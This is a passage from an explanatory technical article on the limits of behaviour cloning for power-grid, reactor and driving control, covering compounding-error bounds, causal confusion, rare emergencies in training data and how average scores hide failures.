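where π is the cloned policy. This is close to what Cocchioni and colleagues recommend, which is to optimise first and adapt to the operator's preferences where that is feasible. If three switching actions would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95% of its limit, and δ is two percentage points, the operator's habits decide between the first two. When only one action prevents a blackout, they have no say. The scheme still relies on J, so an unwritten reason for avoiding the cheapest action counts only if an alternative lies within the tolerance.

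## Why do small copying errors grow when the model is in control?

Measures of agreement score a policy on states that an operator reached. When the policy runs the system, its actions determine which states it reaches, and one wrong action can lead to a state unlike any in the records. The policy is then more likely to err again, and the next error takes it further from the recorded states. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

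### From one wrong action to a lost shift

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions in a run. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy's action at step t differs from the expert's, in the state the expert would have reached by then, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the run. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a line is overloaded and 0 if none is. The argument has three steps:

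1. Imagine the expert and the policy running identical grids with the same demand and weather. While they choose the same actions, they stay in the same state. The probability that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that, ε gives no information about the policy, because it covers only states the expert visits. In the worst case, step t and every later step cost 1 more than they would have under the expert, which adds T − t + 1.
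3. Adding up the possibilities gives

expected extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = T²ε

With a decision every five minutes, T = 100 covers a little over eight hours, roughly one dispatcher's shift. If the policy errs once in a thousand decisions (ε = 0.001), the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 bad steps per shift. If each error caused only one bad step and the policy then recovered, the figure would be Tε = 0.1.

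A policy can do as badly as the bound allows. Suppose it makes a fatal error at the first step in 10% of shifts and no errors in the others. Its average error rate on the expert's states can still be 0.001, but it loses an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps per shift. If the errors are instead spread evenly and the policy never recovers, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, still nearly 50 times the loss without compounding.

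The bound assumes that the error rate is measured on new states that the expert would meet, since the error on the training data may be much lower. It also assumes that the penalty for a step can't exceed 1, so a blackout that outlasts the shift is undercounted. The derivation above further assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes nothing about whether the system can recover.

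*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound for systems that can recover from mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 3, the bound in the example above is 0.3. A dispatcher can often reverse a bad substation split at the next step, so u is small. If the split starts a cascade, u is close to T and the improvement disappears. This error rate can't be measured from ordinary logs, but it can be measured with *dataset aggregation*, in which the expert labels states that the policy reached.

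Power grids often tolerate copying errors. The networks that de Jong and colleagues trained disagreed with their teachers often enough to make T²ε far larger than the length of the day, yet they nearly always kept the intact grid running. The bound describes the worst case and poorly predicts how a particular policy will perform.

### When longer runs don't make cloning harder

For 14 years, the quadratic bound was a standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid it. They count the share of runs, ρ, that contain any disagreement with the expert, rather than the errors per step. If R is the most reward that a run can earn, the policy falls short of the expert by at most R·ρ.

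The share ρ need not grow with the length of the run. Suppose that training selects from a fixed list of candidate policies and that one of them is the expert's. A candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a share ρ of runs has a probability of only (1 − ρ)ⁿ of matching all n recorded runs. With enough runs, only candidates with a small ρ survive, however long each run is. Foster and colleagues' full result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

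shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 recorded shifts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.85 for shifts of 100 steps worth up to 1 each. For shifts of 200 steps it is 1.7, so it doubles where the older analysis would have it quadruple. (A real network has vastly more possible settings, so these figures only illustrate how the bound scales.) In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to be independent of length, the shortfall didn't grow as runs became longer.

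Control rooms satisfy some of the conditions better than others. The policy must use the same parameters at every time step, which a single network does. The expert's policy must also be among the candidate policies, and it isn't when operators act on information missing from the logs.

The result above also requires an expert who never varies, but operators do vary. For a variable expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of their length when every step carries a reward. The variation matters only as much as the actions' consequences differ. It can increase the number of runs needed if some dispatchers choose a remedy that fails an hour later, but not if they alternate between two remedies that work equally well.

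Having the expert label the states the policy visits doesn't improve on this result in general. Foster and colleagues construct cases in which no method does better, even when it has these labels and the system recovers easily from mistakes. They add that their theory may not capture some practical benefits of these labels, for instance when the model can't represent the expert exactly.

### Why quantities are harder to copy

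Both analyses count any output that doesn't exactly match the operator's action as an error, which suits a list of switching actions but not a generator setting. If a model outputs 49.9 MW where the operator chose 50 MW, that counts as an error, and if it happens at every step, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. We might hope that such small differences stay small, at least in a plant that settles by itself after a disturbance.

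*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that copying errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and consistent. In some such systems, the error after T steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ, a factor of about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This holds for any method that learns only from the expert's runs and produces a smooth policy based on the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2ᵀ, more than a million after 20 steps, whatever kind of policy the method produces.

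The core of the proof is a pair of plants that look the same in the records. Let x and y be two deviations from target, and suppose the expert's runs show y varying while x stays at zero. Both plants settle by themselves if nobody acts, and the expert responds to y in the same way in both. The learner copies that response. In the first plant, however, x was stable only because of its interaction with y, and the copied response cancels that interaction. For one choice of the proof's free parameter, each step then multiplies any deviation in x by

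1.2 + a in the first plant, and a − 0.95 in the second

where a is how strongly the learner responds to x. The records contain no deviation in x, so they give no information about a. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes both factors 1.075 in size, and any other value makes one of them larger. A deviation of 0.001 therefore grows to about 1.4 within 100 steps in at least one of the plants.

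In experiments on a system built this way, the clone got worse at controlling the system during training, even as its validation loss fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy in the long run, because the plant damped them. Selecting a model by its accuracy on held-out records can therefore favor one that performs worse when it is in control.

It is also a worst case, and it can sometimes be avoided. A learner that knows how the plant responds can reject policies that would destabilise it, and grid and plant companies usually have simulators that could provide this knowledge. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works, with limited error growth, when the expert's states are spread widely enough. Operators' records probably fall between these two cases. Weather and demand disturb the system, but a competent operator keeps the most important deviations small,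 so the records cover those deviations worst.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give guarantees for two common practices in robotics. The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. If the plant is stable by itself, it damps an error before the policy can respond and make it worse. The second, for plants that aren't stable by themselves, is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data include recoveries. Neither practice transfers easily to a control room. A policy carrying out eight actions without checking the state won't respond if a line trips after the second, and nobody would randomly disturb a live grid to collect data, though this could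 be done in a simulator.

Why chunking helps is not yet settled. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a policy working from past states reduces compounding error as much as chunking does, so the benefit may not come from making fewer decisions. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced action errors at individual states and tracked their effects. The errors clearly died away from only a few states, and growth was common where the measurements were conclusive. The paper concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly rather than expect it to emerge from ordinary imitation.

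Dividing a quantity into intervals, as several of the air traffic models do, helps only if the intervals are chosen well. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), simple bins can keep the error when the model is in control comparable to the error on the expert's states. Some learned divisions look accurate on the expert's states but produce much larger errors when the model is in control, because small changes in state make the action jump.

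The risk from copying errors also depends on the equipment that carries out the model's commands. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose low-level controllers move a joint to the position the policy requests. Its bound on the risk of failure depends on the model's validation loss multiplied by how much the low-level controller amplifies errors, so a model with a lower loss can be riskier if its controller is stiff and poorly damped. Plants have the same arrangement whenever a policy sets a target and a conventional controller moves the valve.

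### Learning the wrong cue

The errors discussed so far are small differences from a basically correct rule, but a model can also match the records almost perfectly with a rule that is useless in control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this problem, in which the model bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's decisions but doesn't cause them.

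The easiest such cue is the operator's last action. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps, and during one stretch of ten a dispatcher raises a generator's output to relieve a line. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only when the stretch begins and when it ends, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A model that had learned to respond to the line's condition might well score lower. Once the model is in control, though, the last action is its own. If it follows this rule and starts by doing nothing, it will never act, whatever happens to the line. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) attributes this kind of copying to the strong correlation between an expert's successive actions. The air traffic model of Bastas and Vouros could have used this shortcut, because it received the previous point's label as an input.

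The cue can also be a sign of the operator's response. Suppose a plant operator who sees a reactor overheating switches the coolant controller to manual and then opens the valve. The log records the switch as part of the state. Operators react at slightly different temperatures, but they always switch to manual first, so the switch predicts the valve action better than the temperature does. A model trained on this log learns to open the valve when the controller is in manual. When the model is in control and the reactor overheats, the valve stays shut because nobody has switched the controller to manual.

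More records from the same operators would only strengthen the false link. Removing the last action from the input isn't always enough, because a model that receives several past states can infer that action from the changes between them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat problem" as widespread and offers a remedy that needs only recorded data. De Haan and colleagues instead train a policy that can work with many different sets of inputs, then run it in the environment to find which set is right. They tested this method only in fairly simple settings where they had added the misleading cue themselves.

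In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading inputs by changing the state in which a run begins. In a training simulator, an instructor could start some sessions with the coolant controller already in manual and the temperature normal. Operators would leave the valve alone, which would break the link between manual mode and moving the valve. Under certain assumptions, the method never removes an input that the expert uses, but the researchers demonstrated it on only two small control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to discourage a model from relying on irrelevant features. A control room version would need eye-tracking, and an operator's glances at the manual switch could still mislead the model.

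### A cloned reactor controller

Two studies from October 2026 measured how well accurate copying works in an industrial system with a strict safety limit. The main one, *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026), concerns *load-following*, in which a nuclear plant changes its output as demand changes. The available actions are those of a human operator, who adds boron to the coolant to slow the reaction or dilutes it with water to speed the reaction up. But the expert being copied is an optimising controller, which simulates the reactor 30 minutes ahead and searches for the best sequence of actions. This can take up to a minute.

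The *axial offset* is the difference in power between the top and bottom halves of the core, as a share of total power. The safety limit requires it to stay within 5 percentage points of its target at all times. The objective is to minimize the sum of its squared deviations from that target over the run.

Part of the difficulty is that the reactor's variables change at very different speeds. Concentrations of iodine, xenon and boron shift over minutes to hours, while the power distribution and control rods settle in less than a second. Beja-Battais and colleagues therefore gave the network separate encoders for the slow variables, the fast variables and planned demand, which is known half an hour ahead. A final block combines their outputs and chooses the action. The comparison networks use one shared encoder for all inputs.

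All the networks learned from about 80,000 decisions in 260 simulated 48-hour runs, plus one round of dataset aggregation. The researchers trained each design from 20 random seeds and tested every resulting policy on 500 new 48-hour runs, all of which the optimiser could complete within the limit. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the optimiser's cost.

| Design | Cost, clone alone | Runs within the limit, clone alone | Cost, with fallback | Runs within the limit, with fallback |
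|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 1.166 | 94.2% | 1.094 | 99.8% |
| Shared encoder, twice the size | 1.130 | 93.6% | 1.074 | 99.8% |
| Separate encoders | 1.074 | 97.4% | 1.053 | 99.9% |
| Separate encoders, decorrelated features | 1.083 | 97.0% | 1.057 | 99.9% |

Separating the variables helped more than doubling the network's size. But even the best design broke the safety limit in 2.6% of runs, although its actions differed from the optimiser's by only 0.7% overall.

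The fallback simulates the clone's proposed actions over the next 30 minutes. If the simulated reactor stays within the limit, the system carries them out; otherwise, it calls the optimiser. It called the optimiser at only 1.6% of time steps, so the clone with the fallback was still 6.8 times faster than the optimiser alone, compared with about 15 times for the clone without it. The check depends on an accurate simulator. It also doesn't guarantee that a safe action will still exist after the 30 minutes, and a few runs did fail.

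The researchers then made demand reverse direction at short notice, which never happened in training. On 175 such runs, all still feasible for the optimiser, the best designs stayed within the limit only about a quarter of the time and the shared encoders about a tenth. Costs rose to between 2.9 and 4.7 times the optimiser's. With the fallback, 98.5% to 98.7% of runs stayed within the limit, and the share of rejected steps rose only to 3.1%. Replacing about one proposal in thirty was nearly always enough to prevent failure, which suggests that a few bad actions ruined most of the failed runs.

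Some demands were too abrupt for even the optimiser to stay within the limit. On 500 such runs with ordinary demand patterns, the clone with separate encoders exceeded the limit by about 20% more than the optimiser did, and the shared designs by 34% to 44% more. With the fallback, every design did about as well as the optimiser, but still couldn't meet these demands safely.

The team's shorter paper, *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), tested the designs on 1,000 runs and argues that accurate copying does not by itself make a clone safe. The version with decorrelated features copied the optimiser most closely but broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, against 2.2% for the plain version with separate encoders. This comparison is weak evidence, because the plain version was slightly better on both measures over the 20 seeds of the main study. The broader results still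 support the argument, since every design copied the optimiser to within about 1% and none was safe on its own. The shorter paper also tested using the clone's output as the optimiser's starting guess. Every design then completed all its runs except the larger shared network, which completed 99.6%, but this saved only about 15% of the computing time.

### Equal errors, unequal consequences

Suppose a power line can carry 100 MW and a model's mistake adds 20 MW to its flow. The line stays within its limit if it was carrying 60 MW, but is overloaded if it was carrying 95 MW. The behaviour cloning loss can be the same in both cases.

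Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define the *criticality* of a state as the most harm that a small error could do there:

C(s) = max Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a), over all errors δ within a set limit

Here *a* is the expert's action and *Q* is an estimate of how likely the run is to fail after an action. Estimating *Q* involves freezing a cloned policy and training an adversary that may change each action slightly to make the task fail. The experiments used robot arms, not control rooms. When a robot picked up a hammer, criticality peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. Errors of the same size earlier in the movement were easy to correct.

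In a cube-stacking task, the ordinary clone tended to make larger errors in more critical states. Giving those states more weight in training raised its success rate from 68% to 91%. The average over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although peg insertion did not improve. On a real robot, success rose from 56% to 76% on one task and from 56% to 88% on another, with 25 attempts each. One simpler rule for choosing which states matter, weighting them by how close the gripper was to the object, cut the average success rate to 2%.

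Accuracy may not reflect such differences at all. Suppose 1% of a grid's states are critical, and an error causes an average of 50 bad steps in those states and 0.1 elsewhere. Two models each match the operator 99% of the time. The first model's errors are spread evenly across all states, so over 100 decisions it is expected to cause about 0.6 bad steps. The second model is wrong in every critical state and right everywhere else, so it is expected to cause 50 bad steps over the same number of decisions.

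Finding a grid's critical states this way would require causing many failures, so it would have to be done in a simulator. Giving those states extra weight also helps only if the records contain a good response to them. Ciftci and colleagues note that their method can't discover a recovery that no demonstration includes.

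## What goes wrong when emergencies are rare in the data?

Operators' records often contain very few examples of a good response to an emergency, and sometimes none.

Suppose a city draws its power through three lines, A, B and C. When line A gets close to its limit, dispatchers split a substation, which moves some of A's power to B. This nearly always works. But in one decision out of 10,000, B has just failed on a day of high demand and A is overloaded. Splitting the substation would then push power onto C, which can't carry it, and the city would lose power. The right action is to disconnect some customers before A trips.

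### Four gaps in the records

A model trained on this grid's records could be unprepared for B failing during high demand for several reasons. The simplest is that B seldom fails, and its failures seldom coincide with high demand, so the archive may contain only one or two examples.

The action can be rare even when the state isn't. B might fail every month, but if demand is usually low enough for C to take over, dispatchers almost never have to disconnect anyone. The model then has many examples of the failure and hardly any of the response. (If the designers pruned the action set by frequency, disconnecting customers may not even be on the list.)

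A state can also be a new combination of familiar parts. The archive might contain days when line B was out and days when line C was out for maintenance, but none when both were out. Splitting the substation normally works when one of them is out because the other takes the power, but when both are out, the power has nowhere to go. Splitting is then the wrong action, even though it is the right response to either outage alone. No archive covers all such combinations. The 118-substation test grid has 186 lines, which makes 17,205 possible pairs of failed lines and more than a million sets of three.

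Finally, a state can be missing because operators have always prevented it. If dispatchers always act before A reaches 105% of its limit, the archive doesn't show what the grid looks like at 130%, or what to do there.

More years of records would slowly add examples of rare states, rare actions and some new combinations, but none of line A at 130% as long as dispatchers kept preventing it. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes the range of situations in the demonstrations as the fundamental limit on behaviour cloning, and a longer archive doesn't necessarily cover a wider range.

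### The better the operators, the less their records show

The 130% case is missing because of a selection effect. Suppose line A starts to overload 1,000 times. If dispatchers bring it back in time in 99% of cases, the archive contains ten examples of what happens when they don't. If they improve to 99.9%, it contains one. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) makes the same point about self-driving cars, which produce fewer dangerous events to learn from as they get safer.

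A cloned policy needs those examples more than the dispatchers do, because it will probably make more mistakes. If it fails to relieve line A in 5% of cases, it will have to handle the aftermath in 50 of every 1,000 cases, having trained on only one example of it.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, ran into this problem at the self-driving company Waymo. They had 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days at the wheel without a break, and not one real collision. The data therefore taught the model to avoid collisions only implicitly, and they expected that lesson to generalise poorly. A model trained by pure imitation sometimes got stuck behind a car parked in a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have driven around. (Compounding error also contributed to these failures, so they aren't clean evidence for the selection effect.)

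The few failures in the records are also unrepresentative, because they are the cases that developed too fast, that operators misread, or that nobody could have saved. Operators' actions in these cases are presumably worse than their actions in general, so a clone that copies them faithfully may learn the wrong responses.

Selection can also make a dangerous state look harmless. Someone using the archive to estimate how often an overload of line A leads to a blackout might get zero, because dispatchers stepped in each time. Their small, early corrections would then look unnecessary.

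When emergencies are rare, near misses are the best remaining training data. The longer preprint of Liu and Feng's argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), says that crashes alone are not enough for training, and that the rare events should include narrowly avoided crashes. The equivalent in a control room is an operator's late but successful rescue, which shows both a state close to disaster and an action that worked.

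### Counting the examples

If, ignoring routine splits, an emergency requires action in one of every 10,000 decisions and "do nothing" is right in the rest, a model that never acts is 99.99% accurate. Such an emergency would be about 14 times rarer than a controller's action in the Spanish flight data, which had one action per 700 track points.

Now suppose the training set has 20,000 decisions, or about ten weeks at one every five minutes. It should contain two emergencies on average. The chance that it contains none is

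0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

Emergencies also differ from each other. If there are ten equally common kinds, each occurs once in 100,000 decisions, and the chance that a particular kind is missing is

0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

So about eight of the ten kinds of emergency will typically be absent from a ten-week archive. To have a 95% chance of recording a particular kind at least once, the company would need about 300,000 decisions, or nearly three years of data. These figures assume that emergencies occur independently. In practice, storms and heatwaves cause several at once, so if the average rate is the same, a ten-week archive is even more likely to contain no emergencies.

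Learning to recognise the emergencies that are in the data also barely lowers the loss. A model that gives "act" a probability of 0.0001 in every state has an average loss of about 0.001, so recognising every emergency perfectly could lower the loss by no more than that. If a choice between two routine splits comes up in 1% of decisions, raising the probability of the dispatcher's choice from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the average loss by 0.0018, more than recognising every emergency in the archive would.

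### When a 1% chance is enough to act

When emergencies are rare, one can remain unlikely even after a strong warning sign. Suppose that emergencies make up 1 in 10,000 cases, and that a certain drop in voltage is 100 times likelier in an emergency than at other times. Observing the drop raises the probability of an emergency from 0.01% to only about 1%. "Do nothing" is still by far the most probable action, so a model that always picks the most probable action will do nothing.

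Whether that is a mistake depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of an emergency, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm, here disconnecting customers for nothing. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or equivalently M/F > (1 − p)/p

After the voltage drop, the right-hand side is 9,999/100, so the dispatcher should act if a missed emergency is at least about 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. A citywide blackout could easily be 1,000 times as harmful as briefly disconnecting one district. If so, the dispatcher should act whenever the probability of an emergency is above about 0.1%.

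The behaviour cloning loss contains neither M nor F, since it weights every recorded pair equally.

Still, a clone can learn the cost ratio indirectly, because the operators' choices reflect it. If dispatchers had seen only the same voltage drop as the model, they would have disconnected customers every time, and the model would have learned to do the same. But if information missing from the log, such as a telephone call, let dispatchers act only in the real emergencies, the model learns that they disconnect customers after 1% of such drops.

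One could instead weigh the harm of a missed emergency (M) against the harm of a false alarm (F) after training, and have the model act whenever the probability of an emergency, p, exceeds F/(M + F). This requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which are hard to get from two examples. It also produces many false alarms. With this warning sign, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. They may still be worth accepting under the formula, but F should then include the risk that operators stop taking the alarms seriously. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing predictors of rare dangerous events tend to be either too cautious or prone to missing them.

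### The curse of rarity

Some of the best measurements of rarity come from driving, because companies log millions of miles. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's logs for unusual and difficult situations. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Even this overstates how common emergencies are, since the selection includes roadworks and unusual vehicles that a careful driver handles without danger.

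Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" describes how the rarity of emergencies affects training. At each training step, the program uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which determines how to change the network's parameters. If emergencies make up one decision in 10,000 and a batch has 100 decisions, about 99% of batches contain no emergency. When a batch does contain one, it is usually the only one, so everything the network learns about emergencies in that step comes from a single example.

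Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient, one that uses all the data and one that sets the contribution of ordinary events to zero. Under two assumptions, both are right on average, but the variance of the estimate from all the data is at least 10ʳ times as large, where

r = −log₁₀(share of critical events)

In the example, r is 4 and the factor is 10,000.

The two assumptions are that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that a typical example's gradient is about equally large in ordinary and critical events. In behaviour cloning, these seem to hold at different times. Early in training, the first fails because ordinary examples all push the network towards "do nothing" and so contribute a great deal. Later they contribute little, but the second fails because emergencies now have much larger gradients than the rest. Liu and Feng say that neither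 assumption has to hold exactly. The shortage of informative batches is real, but the factor of 10,000 is best taken as an illustration.

They also argue that this is more than ordinary class imbalance, because standard remedies can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1.

### Acting too late or not at all

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) showed early on, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, that routine data can teach a model not to act. They trained networks on up to 100 hours of simulated driving by a program that could see the whole simulation. In such data, a car that is standing still is nearly always still a moment later. The networks learned this pattern too strongly, so their cars sometimes stopped and never started again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia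 problem.

As the amount of training data grew, a larger share of trips failed because the car stayed put, and most of the best results came from using only 10 of the 100 hours. The researchers attribute this to the extra hours mostly repeating common behaviour and adding little variety. Another uneventful year of grid records might similarly strengthen a model's tendency to do nothing, though nobody has tested this in a control room. The networks that de Jong and colleagues trained already predicted rare actions less often than their teachers used them.

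Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough condition for when a clone will learn to repeat the last action. Training will favour this shortcut if the expert changes action less often than a policy that controls the system well makes errors in predicting the expert's actions. For example, if dispatchers change their action in 0.2% of steps, and a good policy disagrees with them in 0.5% because people's timing varies, repeating the last action has the lower error. Wen and colleagues don't present this as a proof, but it explains why rarer interventions make the problem more likely.

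A clone may also respond too late. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of an expert who brakes on seeing a pedestrian, and a clone that keeps doing what it was doing and brakes late or never, even though its errors on both the training and the validation data are low. Bansal and colleagues describe a model that stops at a stop sign only if its input shows that it has already begun to slow down, so in practice it never stops. On the grid, line A trips after about 15 minutes, so a model that disconnects customers 20 minutes after the dispatcher would have is too late, but it could still match the records at 9,998 of 10,000 steps.

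The model may even have all the information it needs. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined the collisions of two driving models in simulated dangerous scenes. DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle it hit in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. Training only the planning part of each model on 50 artificial dangerous scenes reduced collisions by about half, so a lack of suitable examples was probably a major cause.

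### The usual remedy at the wrong time

In the three-line example, a clone may well recognise that line A needs relief. It then splits the substation, as dispatchers have done hundreds of times, and this brings down line C. Doing nothing would have been better, because it would at least leave the dispatcher some time to take over.

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, describe a version of this problem in driving. At a junction where nearly everyone goes straight on, a cloned policy given a different destination may plan an unreasonable path. They test for this by changing a car's destination while keeping its recent movements the same. Ordinary test data rarely separate the effects of movements and destination, because a driver's past movements usually reveal the destination.

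The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how familiar measures can combine badly in a real grid. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, power had been oscillating across the grid that day. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations using the measures in their common protocol. But the measures also reduced the flow on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range.

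Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils. They had to disconnect some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and manual switching was too slow to connect the rest. Large groups of generators began to disconnect at 12:32:57 as the voltage rose. By 12:33:21, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Automatic systems disconnected customers, the standard defence when a grid is short of power, but this couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

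No learned policy was involved in the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists many interacting factors rather than a single cause, including how generators controlled their voltage, and calls the event the first of its kind. Still, a clone trained on the region's earlier records would presumably have learned to damp oscillations in the same way, but would have had no example of a cascade caused by overvoltage. Even an archive that covers the blackout could miss the whole 24-second cascade if it only has five-minute snapshots.

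### Confidence without evidence

One might hope that a model would at least be unsure in a state it has never seen. Often it won't be. Suppose a simple model has learned from routine records that dispatchers split the substation more often as line A's loading ρ rises:

P(split) = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(ρ − 0.95)))

The model gives splitting a probability of 73% at a loading of 0.97 and 92% at 1.00, which may fit the records well. At 1.30, where there are no records and splitting would cause a blackout, it gives more than 99.9999%. The probability is highest where there is no data because the formula continues the trend.

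A large network's behaviour in rare situations can depend on chance. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. In dense traffic, one crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. Each network's output probabilities would reflect only its own habit, so they wouldn't reveal that another training run had produced the opposite one.

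Training several networks and comparing their outputs would reveal some of this uncertainty, but not a mistake they all learned from the same routine data, such as splitting the substation whenever A is overloaded.

### Averages that conceal the failures

An average score can hide all of these failures. Codevilla and colleagues' best model completed 97% of trips through empty streets in its training town, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90%, 56% and 24%. Anyone who tested it mainly on empty streets would have concluded that it generalised well.

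Later driving models show a similar contrast. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had collision rates below 0.1% on ordinary recorded driving, but Seyam and colleagues measured rates of 28.0% and 37.5% in a simulator designed to provoke collisions. These rates aren't directly comparable, since the first are averages over moments in recorded scenes and the second are the share of runs with a collision when the model was in control. Still, the low rates on recorded driving gave no indication that the models would collide so often in the simulator.

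The usual error measure can even point the wrong way. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two driving models on artificial dangerous scenes and then let them drive in the same type of simulator. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, although its planned paths moved further from the recorded ones. A model called UniAD moved much closer to the recorded paths, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. (The two studies report very different rates for the original SparseDrive on the same benchmark, 28.0% and 52.7%, so their figures are best compared only within each study.)

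Part of the reason is that scoring a path by its distance from the recorded one treats the expert's choice as the only good one. Xu and colleagues point out that several paths may be reasonable in an emergency, including one that leaves the road.

Even an average over rare events can hide one type of event that a model handles badly. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), two versions of a driving model had an overall collision rate of 5.6%. They had no collisions in scenes with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or roadworks, but collided in 12.5% of runs at complex intersections.

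### An experiment with rare tasks

These driving studies don't isolate the effect of having fewer examples. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Beyond the Majority*, using a simulated robot arm. They chose ten tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate or a wine bottle on a rack, and built two training sets. The balanced set has 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task. In the long-tailed set, the number falls steadily from 46 for the most common task to 5 for the rarest. They trained the same pretrained model on each set and tested it 90 times per task.

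| | Balanced set | Long-tailed set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success, three common tasks | 73.7% | 54.1% |
| Mean success, seven rare tasks | 42.9% | 14.8% |

Two of the rare tasks, with eight and five demonstrations, never succeeded after training on the long-tailed set.

To find out where the robot failed, Zhu and colleagues divided each run into an approach phase, in which the arm moves to the object, and an execution phase, in which it completes the task. For each phase they calculated the relative risk, which is the probability of failure with the long-tailed set divided by the probability with the balanced set, so 100% means no difference. For execution, they counted only runs in which the approach had succeeded. The geometric mean of the relative risk across the rare tasks was 401% in the approach phase and 164% in the execution phase.

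One study concludes that scarce data mainly damages spatial reasoning, the ability to judge where an object is relative to the robot arm. Adding artificial approach movements for the rare tasks raised mean success across all ten tasks from 26.5% to 36.1%, which supports this conclusion. Showing the rare demonstrations more often had little effect, with mean success between 25.1% and 27.1%.

But the contrast between the phases is weaker than it looks. Execution already failed so often with the balanced set that its relative risk could not have exceeded about 214%, even if every long-tailed run that reached execution had failed there. The approach figure also depends partly on very small counts, including one task with two approach failures in 90 balanced runs.

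The two sets also differ in size, with 435 demonstrations in one and 154 in the other. The most common task had 46 demonstrations in both, yet its success rate fell from 78.9% to 56.7%. Some of the drop in success on the rare tasks must therefore come from having less data overall, but the experiment can't show how much.

The study's percentages don't carry over to control rooms because it concerns robot manipulation, where a hand has to reach the right spot. Choosing a switching action doesn't require that. In other respects the robot's problem was easier, because it was told in words which task to perform and had at least five good demonstrations of each. A policy trained to imitate a dispatcher would first have to recognise the emergency, possibly without having seen one in training.

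### Would a larger model cope?

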